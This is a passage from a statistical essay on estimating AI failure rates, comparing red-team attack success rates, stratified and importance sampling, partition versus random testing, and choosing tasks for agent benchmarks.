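The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter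 measure, at 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model could solve a family when it had several chances. The best five models solved every family at least once, so their remaining errors were failures to use an ability reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

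These scores are far higher than the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because this exam's filter was much weaker. A question qualified if the panel made even one error in 20 answers. If each model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the panel would still have a 46% chance of making at least one error, so many questions that models usually get right could qualify. The exam is good evidence that a model can score well on a single try per question and still be inconsistent. It doesn't estimate how often models fail on simple questions in daily use, because its questions were chosen for how surprising a wrong answer would be rather than how often people ask them.

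### A failure rate without a profile

Any rate from chosen inputs has the same problem. If 20 of 50 tests inside the invented pocket fail, the failure rate is 40%, or 286 times the overall rate. This can still be a good estimate for the pocket itself if the tester drew the 50 conversations at random from the pocket's real traffic, in which case the 95% interval is about 26% to 55%. If the tester also knows that the pocket is 0.1% of all traffic, they can calculate that it adds about 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

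Adversarial testers seldom sample inputs at random. They follow up whatever seems to be working, so their collection leans towards the worst inputs in the region they search. Reweighting could correct for this only if they knew how likely their search was to select each input and how likely users were to send it, and they usually know neither.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader judged successful, and companies use it to compare models or to show that a new safeguard works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. In their view, an attack success rate is an estimate of a quantity that testers have to define by specifying what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make and how often, and what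 information and resources attackers have. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and both measurements are valid.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. A larger trial would give more precise figures, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

They give an invented case in which the weaker of two methods of attack gets the higher score, 65% against 40%. Its developers allowed ten tries at each request and counted any success, while the developers of the other method allowed only one try. An attack that works on 10% of tries would score 65% under the first rule, even though the other method is four times as likely to work on a given try.

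A tester also cannot always convert one rule into the other. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests at different temperature settings. The average success rate for a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied. This variation affects how much repeated tries help. In the invented pocket, if every input fails 40% of the time, five tries at each would produce at least one failure for 92% of inputs. If two-fifths of the inputs always fail and the rest never do, five tries would produce a failure for only 40%.

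Graders cause further trouble when they disagree about whether a vague or useless reply counts as a success. Kaur adds that a high success rate can be uninformative even when it is measured properly. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both a safe model and an unsafe one, its success does not help a tester tell which kind they have.

### Questions filtered against a model

Testing two models on the same inputs with the same grader solves many of these problems, but the comparison can still be unfair if testers selected the inputs by running one of the two. Suppose that models A and B each fail on a tenth of a large set of questions, that their failures are independent, and that each model always repeats its answer when asked the same question again. If a tester keeps only the questions that A got wrong, A will score 0% on them and B will score 90%, even though the two are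 equally good. If the tester instead keeps every question that either model got wrong, A and B will each score about 47%, but an equally good third model whose failures are also independent would score 90%.

Real models share many of their mistakes, so the bias is smaller than in this example. In 2021, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued that adversarially built tests of language understanding guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities they are supposed to measure. Benchmark builders still filter questions against models, because a test that every model passes cannot be used to compare them.

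The filter behind Humanity's First Exam used models from three companies, so the disadvantage doesn't fall on a single model. A question that only a fourth company's model would get wrong was still excluded, which may inflate that company's scores. Readers can take this into account because Kelly and colleagues name the models and state the rule. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also removed questions that were too easy for models, but it doesn't state which models it used, what the threshold was or how many questions it removed. The paper acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is therefore unknown.

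### What testers can claim after finding a failure

Suppose a red team finds the invented pocket, tests 50 real conversations drawn at random from it, and sees 20 fail. The team can claim that this version of the assistant, with these settings and this grader, can fail in this way and does so in roughly 26% to 55% of such conversations. If someone could profit from the failure, the team can add that an attacker who is free to retry will probably succeed within a few attempts. These claims are enough to justify working on a fix, and they stay true of this version even if the profile changes, as long as the conversations within the pocket remain similar.

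The team cannot say how often users will encounter the failure until it knows how much traffic falls in the pocket, and it has no estimate of how many other pockets exist. If the team had written the 50 conversations itself, the 40% would apply only to those conversations. If it had found no failures, the strength of its claim would depend on how likely its search was to find one.

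## The case for testing groups of inputs separately and weighting the results

Few random tests fall in the invented failure pocket, and tests aimed only at the pocket cannot give a failure rate for all traffic. A compromise is to test suspect groups far more heavily than their share of use, then weight the results to correct for this. Zhao accepts that one set of tests can both find failures and estimate their rate, provided the tester makes this correction.

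### Weighting each group by its share of use

Suppose a tester divides all conversations into groups that don't overlap and together cover everything. Group h makes up a share wₕ of use and has a failure rate pₕ. The tester draws conversations at random from each group and finds that a share fₕ of them fail. The stratified estimate multiplies each group's result by its share of use and adds the products:

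estimated failure rate = Σₕ wₕ · fₕ

Two lines show that the estimate is unbiased:

average of fₕ = pₕ, because the tests in group h are a random sample of that group

average of Σₕ wₕ · fₕ = Σₕ wₕ · pₕ = failure rate

Suppose 0.1% of the inputs a system receives in use belong to a group on which it often fails. A tester runs 1,000 tests from that group and 1,000 from the rest, and sees 400 failures in the first set and one in the second. The unweighted failure rate is about 20%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of inputs in use gives 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.14%, which is the correct estimate of the failure rate in use.

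Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove the same result for a fixed pool of test questions. It holds for any grouping and any split of the tests among the groups, as long as every group gets at least one. A poor choice of groups therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Reweighting a sample with known selection probabilities

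A tester can also give every input its own chance of selection. Let T(x) be the probability that a test uses input x, and Q(x) the probability of x in use. After n independent draws from T, the reweighted estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ [Q(xᵢ) / T(xᵢ)] · failureᵢ

where failureᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. Statisticians call this importance sampling. An input that is ten times as common in the test as in use counts for a tenth as much. The proof is again short:

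average of one term = Σₓ T(x) · [Q(x) / T(x)] · p(x)

= Σₓ Q(x) · p(x) = failure rate

T cancels out, so the tester can choose almost any test distribution, as long as T(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in use and can fail.

Nobody can write down Q(x) for a whole conversation, but the tester needs only the ratio of Q to T. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got this ratio without knowing Q. They tested two simulated agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. They trained a network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure, using records of earlier, weaker versions of each agent. They drew starting situations at random from normal use and kept each with a probability a(x) that rose with the predicted risk. Each kept situation gets the weight A/a(x), where A is the average of a(x) over normal use. They knew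 a(x) because they had set it themselves, and they could estimate A by averaging a(x) over a large random sample without running the agent.

Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 runs for the driving agent instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 runs, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000. The same method would work on a log of real conversations if a program scored each one for risk and picked the risky ones more often.

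Uesato and colleagues also derived the best test distribution, in which an input's chance of being tested is proportional to its probability in use times the square root of its failure probability. If two inputs are equally likely in use and one fails 400 times as often, it should be tested 20 times as often. Poor predictions of failure probability make the estimated failure rate less precise but do not bias it.

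### The best split of 2,000 tests

With groups, the tester has to decide how many tests each one gets. The squared standard error of the stratified estimate is

Σₕ wₕ² · Sₕ² / nₕ

where nₕ is the number of tests in group h and Sₕ is the standard deviation of a single result in that group. For a pass-or-fail result, Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, point out, one more test lowers a group's term by wₕ² · Sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)), so the tester can find the best split by repeatedly adding a test where it lowers the total most. The result closely follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which gives each group tests in proportion to wₕ · Sₕ.

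In the running example, wₕ · Sₕ is 0.0316 for ordinary conversations and 0.00049 for the pocket, so the pocket should get about 31 of the 2,000 tests, about 15 times its share of use. With this split, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.072 percentage points, compared with 0.084 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 2,700 tests to reach the same standard error.

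The gain is small because ordinary conversations cause most of the failures and nearly all of the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues found similar gains on real benchmarks. They sorted questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers varied over ten tries, then estimated a larger model's accuracy. On a set of academic questions, even the ideal split between these groups cut the average squared error by only about 17%, compared with 26% in the running example. Across four benchmarks, their practical version of the method reduced the expert grading needed for a given precision by 15% to 28%.

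### When some failures cost more

Now suppose that a failure in the pocket does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If an ordinary failure costs 1, the average cost per conversation is

0.999 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.041

and almost all of it comes from the pocket.

A random sample of 2,000 inputs gives a very poor estimate of this figure, because the standard error is 0.045, which is larger than the true value. Each pocket failure in the sample adds 100/2,000, or 0.05, to the estimate. A tester who finds none, which happens 45% of the time, will put the average cost at about 0.001, while a tester who finds one will put it at about 0.051.

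To find the best split for estimating the average cost, the tester multiplies each group's standard deviation by the cost of a failure there. The pocket's figure rises from 0.00049 to 0.049, above the 0.0316 for ordinary conversations, so the pocket should get about 1,216 of the 2,000 tests. With that split, the standard error falls to 0.0018, which a random sample would need more than 1.2 million tests to match.

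| Tests in the pocket | Standard error of the failure rate (percentage points) | Standard error of the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 (random sample) | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| 31 | 0.072 | 0.0088 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.0018 |
| 1,216 | 0.113 | 0.0018 |

Testing groups of inputs separately helps when harm is concentrated in a small group that the tester can identify. It does little to improve an estimate of the overall failure rate when most failures are scattered through ordinary use. The best split of tests for estimating average harm gives a less precise failure rate than random sampling does. The exact split matters less, because giving each group 1,000 tests estimates average harm almost as well as the best split.

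Software engineers were already accounting for the cost of failures in the 1990s. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, added the cost of errors to a standard reliability model and compared random and partition testing by the upper limits each could put on expected cost. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, derived the test distribution that gives the most precise unbiased estimate of that cost.

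The best split of tests depends on a judgement about how much worse a pocket failure is than an ordinary one. If it were 10 times as bad instead of 100, the pocket's best share would be 269 tests.

### Finding the split with a pilot sample

The best split depends on the failure rates, which the tester is trying to measure. Testers usually start with a pilot sample, running a few tests in each group to estimate the standard deviations, and then divide the remaining tests accordingly. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes this two-step procedure for deciding how often to repeat each question.

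A small pilot can lead the tester to divide the remaining tests badly. Suppose the tester starts with 200 ordinary conversations and 50 from the pocket. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 will fail. If none does, the estimated standard deviation for ordinary conversations will be zero, and the rule will assign every remaining test to the pocket. The tester can prevent this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each group before calculating the standard deviations. If the pilot found no ordinary failures and 20 in the pocket, the tester would then give the pocket 823 of the 2,000 tests. The standard error of the average cost would be about 0.0019, close to the lowest possible.

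Morikawa and colleagues simulated the two-step procedure on five groups whose failure rates ranged from 2% to 35%. With very small pilots, its squared error was 4 to 38 times that of the ideal split. Giving every group the same number of tests produced at most 1.5 times the ideal split's squared error, so a tester who can run only a very small pilot may do better to skip it and test every group equally.

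The paper's own method chooses one test at a time. Before each test, it draws a plausible standard deviation for each group from a probability distribution that narrows as results come in. A group with few tests still has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes draws a high value for it and tests it again. In the same simulation, this method kept the squared error within about 15% of the ideal.

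Liu and colleagues avoid a pilot by using a smaller model's answers to predict how much a larger one's results will vary. This works only if similar questions are hard for both models. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that dividing the tests among groups based on predicted variation sometimes did worse than the baseline. Dividing them in proportion to group size was more accurate in those cases, but it missed the large gains from using the predictions on other tasks.

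### Large weights make estimates unstable

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single sample. Suppose a tester puts 1,800 of the 2,000 tests in the pocket and leaves 200 for everything else. Each ordinary test has a weight of about 10, so one ordinary failure adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. About 82% of the time, the tester will find no ordinary failures and report a failure rate of about 0.04%. The other 18% of the time, the estimate will be about 0.54% or more. The estimates average to the true rate of 0.14% over many repetitions, but no single estimate will be close to it.

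Weights for individual inputs carry a greater risk of this kind, because one bad prediction can produce an enormous weight. *Operation is the hardest teacher*, a paper on testing image classifiers, argues that tests that merely imitate expected use are inefficient for reliable systems, since most of them pass. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight ways of choosing 200 test images, several of which favoured images the classifier was unsure about. On handwritten digits, one simple weighted method exposed about 70 errors on average, compared with 15 for random sampling. On two sets of colour photographs, it exposed nearly twice as many as random sampling. Most of the methods gave similarly accurate estimates overall.

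One method that combined groups with unequal selection was much less stable. Its estimate jumped whenever it selected an image that the classifier had confidently mislabeled, because it rarely selected such images and gave them large weights. In three cases its error was smaller with 50 tests than with 800.

Liu and colleagues saw the same problem with language models. When they weighted each question individually, the estimates were no better than those from random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model sometimes assigned high confidence to its answer to a question that the larger model got wrong, and the weights on those questions dominated the result. Grouping is safer because every test in a group has the same weight, and the tester can keep that weight moderate by giving each group a minimum number of tests.

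### Unknown groups and uncertain shares

Testers can only separate out a group that someone has thought of. Suppose the assistant has a second pocket with the same size, failure rate and cost as the first, but nobody has noticed it. Its conversations are counted as ordinary, and the best split for estimating the average cost leaves only 784 tests for ordinary conversations. Those tests have a 27% chance of finding at least one failure from the second pocket, compared with 55% for a random sample of 2,000.

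The stratified estimate is still unbiased because the tester draws the ordinary conversations at random, but its true standard error is about 0.07, not 0.0018. A tester who saw no failure from the second pocket would have no reason to doubt the smaller figure. Relatedly, Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas because a method designed only to estimate the average precisely may give few tests to a small group that matters for safety or fairness.

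The shares of use are also estimates. If the known pocket made up 0.2% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the average cost would be 0.081, almost double, and extra tests inside the pocket would not reveal the mistake. To estimate the share, the tester can sort a random sample of past conversations into groups. This takes less work than testing, because nobody has to run the model or grade a reply, but the sample must be large. With 100,000 conversations, about 100 would fall in the pocket, and the uncertainty about its share would add a standard error of 0.004 to the average cost, more than twice the error from the tests.

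Programs that sort conversations also make mistakes. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary conversations, the pocket would appear twice its real size. The tester can avoid this error by defining the group as everything the program flags. The group's failure rate would then be about 20% instead of 40%, its share would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and their product would hardly change. Any pocket conversations the program missed would count among the ordinary ones, where random tests could still find them.

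The share also has to use the same unit as the tests. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI put the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05%. A tester who grades single replies needs to weight the results by the share of messages, not the share of users.

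### Why red-team results cannot be reweighted

Testers cannot reweight red-team results because they don't know T(x), the probability that a red-teamer writes prompt x. That probability depends on what the red-teamer has read, which earlier prompts worked and when they stop. One red team could find a failure after ten attempts and another could find it after ten thousand, but the transcripts of the successful attacks would look the same. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which doesn't require knowing T(x).

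Collections of past failures can also miss inputs that only a new model would fail on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Inputs that those models handled well had little or no chance of selection. Where the chance was zero, no reweighting of the results can make up for the missing inputs.

### From a found failure to an estimated rate

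Testers can still get an estimate from a red team's discovery if they use it to decide where to sample. Suppose a red-teamer finds that the hypothetical assistant gives wrong refund advice to a customer who mentions two accounts in one message.

The tester first defines the region that contains the failure, using a rule about the input alone, such as "the customer asks for a refund and mentions more than one account". A rule that mentioned the assistant's mistake would select only failures. If the rule is too narrow and covers only messages almost identical to the red-teamer's, the log might contain none. If it is too broad and covers all refund requests, the estimate will still be valid, but the failure rate in the region will be lower and the tester will need more tests to measure it.

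The tester next estimates the region's share of traffic by applying the rule to a random sample from the log. The tester then draws conversations at random from the part of the log that fits the rule, runs the assistant on them and grades the replies. This sample excludes the original prompt because the red-teamer selected it for making the assistant fail.

Real conversations are better here than prompts written to represent the region, because written prompts can fall outside it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, that seven cases were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless.

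Suppose the region is the invented pocket, with 100 matching conversations in a log sample of 100,000 and 20 failures in 50 tests. At a million conversations a day, about 1,000 would fall in the pocket, and at a 40% failure rate about 400 of those would fail. Allowing for uncertainty in both the pocket's share of conversations and its failure rate, the 95% interval is roughly 240 to 560 failures a day.

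Because the two figures are separate, the tester can update the share without running new tests if the region grows. But if it grows because attackers have learned which wording works, the failure rate inside the region will probably rise too, and the tester will need a fresh sample to measure the increase.

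## Whether chosen tests find more failures than random ones

Partition and adversarial testers put more work into each test than random testers because they expect to find more failures. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute over whether they do to two books from the late 1970s. Glenford Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design test cases, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final testing of a program. Researchers have since used simulations, proofs and, in 2026, AI agents to compare the methods.

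### Two formulas

Most of the software studies ask how likely each method is to find at least one failure with the same number of tests. For n independent random tests and an overall failure rate of θ, the formula from earlier gives

chance that random tests find a failure = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

A partition tester runs nᵢ tests in each group i, where the failure rate is θᵢ. Multiplying the chances that every group's tests all pass gives

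chance that partition tests find a failure = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

The overall rate θ is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the inputs. Both formulas also hold for language models.

In the invented example, where the failure pocket is 0.1% of traffic, the chance of finding at least one failure of any kind with 2,000 tests depends on where the tests go:

| How the tester spends 2,000 tests | Chance of at least one failure |
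|---|---|
| At random | 93.9% |
| 1,998 on ordinary conversations, 2 in the pocket | 95.1% |
| 1,000 on ordinary conversations, 1,000 in the pocket | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 on a different 0.1% of traffic that never fails, 1,000 on everything else | 75.4% |

Splitting the tests in proportion to use helps slightly, a correct suspicion helps more, and a wrong one does worse than chance.

### A near-tie in simulations

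Duran and Ntafos ran the first well-known comparison in 1984. They simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 groups, and partition testing used one test from each group. Each group had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Nearly all the inputs in a group therefore had the same result, which should have favoured partition testing, but random testing performed almost equally well.

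Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of groups, the tests per group, and the failure rates. Partition testing always did better, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in every variant of the original model. In a rerun of one original case, 25 partition tests found a failure 75% of the time and 25 random tests found one 66% of the time. In the case Duran and Ntafos examined, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be the better choice if dividing up the inputs added more than about 28% to the cost of each test.

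An even simpler model helps explain the near-tie. Suppose that k groups are equally common, each gets one test, and all the failures are in one group. If the overall failure rate is θ, that group's failure rate is kθ, which is also the partition tester's chance of finding a failure. With 50 groups and an overall failure rate of 0.1%, this chance is 5%, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. The gap is widest when every input in the failing group fails. The partition tester is certain to find a failure in that case, while k random tests miss the group about 37% of the time when k is large. Random testing is therefore always at least about 63% as effective as partition testing in this model, and it gets close to that limit only when the number of groups is close to 1/θ.

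### Aiming matters more than tidy groups

In these models, the partition tester had no information about where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor therefore made the groups with high failure rates rarer, so that random tests would seldom reach them. Random testing was then as little as 77% as effective as partition testing.

Adding "hidden" groups that random tests almost never reach produced a much larger effect. If the hidden groups failed once in 100,000 inputs, both methods had a 0.025% chance of finding a failure. If they failed once in 100, the partition tester's chance rose to 18%. If they never failed, that chance dropped to 0.005%, a fifth of the random tester's, because most of the partition tests went to groups with no failures.

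In a further experiment with 24 hidden groups and a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better when each group had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. Random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%. So partition testing could still be better when the tester was wrong about most of the groups, but not when the tester was wrong about nearly all of them.

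Whether the inputs in a group behaved alike mattered much less. When Hamlet and Taylor let the failure rates of bad groups range from 20% to 100% instead of 90% to 100%, partition testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness. They concluded that its advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures are likely. This counts against methods designed to cover every feature or line of code regardless of which are likely to fail.

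One proposal, "suspicion testing", concentrates on the parts of a program that people have reason to distrust, such as a routine that the project's least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that changed late in the design, or that makes its author uneasy. Red-teamers do something similar when they return to a subject on which earlier models misbehaved.

### Proportional sampling is never worse than random

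Simulations cover only the cases that someone chooses to simulate. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) analysed the conditions that make partition testing better or worse at finding faults. Partition testing does well when a group of inputs has a high concentration of failures. It can do many times worse than random testing when failures are spread thinly through groups that get too few tests. Most of these conditions depend on failure rates that testers don't know in advance. But if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, whatever the failure rates are.

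Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, generalized some of these results. In this and later work, they showed that the groups can be any size as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size. The proof is short. Let wᵢ be group i's share of the inputs, so that it gets nᵢ = n · wᵢ tests. An average of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean with the same weights, so

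Πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^wᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · (1 − θᵢ) = 1 − θ

Raising both sides to the power n gives

Πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ ≤ (1 − θ)ⁿ

The left side is the chance that all the partition tests pass, and the right side is the chance that all the random tests pass. The partition tests are therefore at least as likely as the random tests to find a failure, and they are equally likely only if every group has the same failure rate.

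Chen and Yu measured a group's size by its number of possible inputs, which suits uniform random testing. The same proof works for operational testing if wᵢ is the group's share of use.

Proportional sampling and random testing find the same number of failures on average, since Σᵢ nᵢθᵢ = nθ. Proportional sampling only makes the number vary less, so the tester is less likely to find none. In the invented example, the gain was 1.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with planted errors. The testers divided the inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests and ran one test in each group. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5% and ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%.

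Chen and Yu later proved the converse, that no other way of dividing the tests is safe for every program. Any other division gives some group less than its proportional share, and all the failures might be in that group. A tester who departs from proportional sampling is therefore relying on a guess about where the failures are.

Ntafos, who had worked on the 1984 simulations, objected in 1998 that proportional sampling was impractical and hardly better than random testing. For example, a group with 0.1% of the inputs should get a tenth of a test in a sample of 100. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every group one test, then giving each further test to the group with the lowest sampling rate so far. The chance of finding a failure is then at least as high as the highest failure rate of any group. In the invented example, one test in the pocket gives at least a 40% chance of finding a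 failure, however few other tests there are.

*PSALM* (2025) builds on this result by extending proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, in which testers check whether the outputs for several related inputs are consistent. Each failure involves a group of inputs rather than a single input, so the original theory may not apply.

### What if failure rates are uncertain?

Chen and Yu's guarantee covers even the worst arrangement of failures, but a tester might care more about the average over all plausible arrangements. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argued that some earlier claims about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong, and in 1999 Gutjahr gave a reason to expect it to do well. He treated each group's failure rate as an unknown drawn from a probability distribution. If there are k groups and their rates are independent with the same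 expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

A hypothetical example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose there are ten groups of inputs, each with a 1% chance that all its inputs fail and a 99% chance that none do. If one group contains nearly all the inputs, ten random tests will probably all land in it, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, the same as a single test. Choosing one test from each group raises that chance to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the groups were equally large, ten random tests would reach six or seven of them on average and have about a 6% chance of finding a failure.

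The argument depends on small groups being as likely to fail as large ones. A tester who believes this has a reason to give small groups more than their proportional share of tests, even without suspecting any particular one. But most of the extra failures in this example are in groups that users seldom reach, so fixing them may do little to improve delivered reliability.

### How much a chosen test can cost

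All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul instead gave them the same amount of time in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015). They imagined a perfect systematic tester who can divide the inputs into groups that entirely pass or entirely fail, and who tests each group once, in random order. Each systematic test takes c times as long as a random one.

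Suppose there are 100 equal groups and c is 2, so each systematic test takes as long as two random ones. In the time it takes to run 80 random tests, the systematic tester covers 40 groups and the random tester about 55. The random tester increasingly repeats groups, so after 160 random tests' worth of time, both have covered about 80. The systematic tester then moves ahead and covers all 100 groups in the time it takes to run 200 random tests.

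Böhme and Paul derived an approximate upper limit on c for groups of any size. If the goal is to reach groups that together contain a share x of all inputs, random testing is faster on average whenever

c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. The limit is about 4.1 for 90% of inputs and 37 for 99%. These figures are generous to the systematic tester. In simulations with a target of 99%, the systematic tester never won if each test took more than 7 times as long as a random one.

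The result changes if the goal is to find as many different errors as possible and most of them are in tiny groups of inputs. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 groups contained less than a millionth of the inputs each. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing would find at least as many in the same total time, even if each test took up to 100 times as long as a random one.

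Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when finding a new group at random is expected to take longer than running one systematic test. If the groups are equal in size and a systematic test takes as long as five random ones, the switch comes after 80% of the groups have been found. In their simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

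Testers of language models don't have such perfect groups, so a real systematic tester has to be cheaper than these limits suggest.

### Spreading tests out

Adaptive random testing tries to find failures with fewer tests than random testing, without knowing where the failures are. It assumes that failing inputs lie close together, so an input near one that has already passed is less likely to fail. The tester generates several random candidates, runs the one farthest from all previous tests, and repeats. Chen and colleagues describe a 1997 study of 12 programs in which this method needed markedly fewer tests to find the first failure in nine programs, with reductions of up to half. The improvement was insignificant in the other three, where the failing inputs were scattered.

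Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand argued in 2011 that adaptive random testing, which chooses tests that differ from earlier ones, was of little practical use. Each candidate has to be compared with every earlier test, and a random tester could run many more tests in that time. They also found that adaptive random testing had only a small advantage when both methods ran the same number of tests.

The objection about time is weaker for AI agents, because computing a distance takes almost no time compared with running an agent on a long task. But the method also needs a distance measure that puts failing tasks close together, and comparing task descriptions may not provide one.

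### Choosing tests for AI agents

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten AI agent benchmarks, covering work from software repair to web browsing. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could check what each method would have found without rerunning any agents. The baseline was a uniform random sample of each benchmark's tasks, which is different from a random sample of real-world use.

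The most successful method for finding failures used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge each task's difficulty without seeing any agent's results. For coding tasks, the model rated five things from 1 to 4, including how hard the fault would be to locate and how large a change was needed. The tester then ran the tasks with the highest combined ratings. A simpler method was to run the tasks with the longest descriptions, and an adaptive random method was to run tasks as different as possible from those already chosen.

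The table gives the number of failures that each method found when it could run only 20% of the tasks. Each figure is the median across agents.

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random | Judged hardest | Longest | Adaptive random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 27.4 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 27.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 19.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 | 88.6 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 87.3 |
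| SWE-bench Mini | 10 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| USACO | 62 | 37.2 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 36.9 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 18 | 11.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| GAIA | 33 | 17.1 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 30.3 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 31.7 |

Choosing the tasks that a judge rated hardest found more failures than random choice on all ten benchmarks, with 14% more on CORE-Bench Hard and 93% more on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Mini's tasks all come from SWE-bench Verified, so its result is not independent evidence. Choosing the longest tasks did better than random choice on eight benchmarks, the same on GAIA and worse on TerminalBench. One version of the judge, which gave each task a single overall rating, chose tasks that produced fewer failures than random ones on CORE-Bench Hard.

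Spreading the tests out didn't help. Adaptive random selection found about as many failures as random choice on every benchmark, and two methods that picked tasks with the most dissimilar wording found fewer on nine of the ten. A method that took tasks in turn from clusters of similar ones beat random choice on nine benchmarks. But it started each cluster with tasks that had varied wording or included an error trace, so its success may have come from that ordering rather than the clusters. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion that aiming at likely failures matters more than how the tester divides the inputs.

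The methods that found the most failures gave the worst estimates of how often agents fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate on the tasks judged hardest typically differed from the rate on the full benchmark by 26 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a random sample. Random samples also gave more accurate estimates than the tasks judged hardest on the other nine benchmarks.

One method sorted tasks into categories, such as the software project they came from, and took one from each in turn. Its estimates had a smaller typical error than random choice on seven benchmarks, but its error on USACO was 14 points, compared with 4 for random choice. The researchers did not reweight the results by category size, so over-represented categories could distort the estimate.

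Hard tasks also cost more to run. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks judged hardest failed 1.9 times as often as a random 100 but cost 1.8 times as much, $80 compared with $45. For $80, a tester could have run about 178 random tasks and found about 49 failures, nearly as many as the 53 from the chosen tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the chosen tasks failed 1.4 times as often but cost 1.6 times as much, so random tasks would have found more failures for the same money. The judge cost only $45.50 for all ten benchmarks, and its ratings can be reused for other agents. A team that has to read through every run may still prefer the chosen tasks, since it would spend less time reading successful runs.

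### When a hunch is worth more than chance

A tester with a hunch has to decide whether a test in the suspected group is a better buy than a random one. Suppose the hunch has probability h of being right. If it is right, the group's failure rate is θₛ, and if it is wrong, the group never fails. If a test in the group costs c times as much as a random test, it finds more failures per unit of cost, on average, when

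h > c · θ / θₛ

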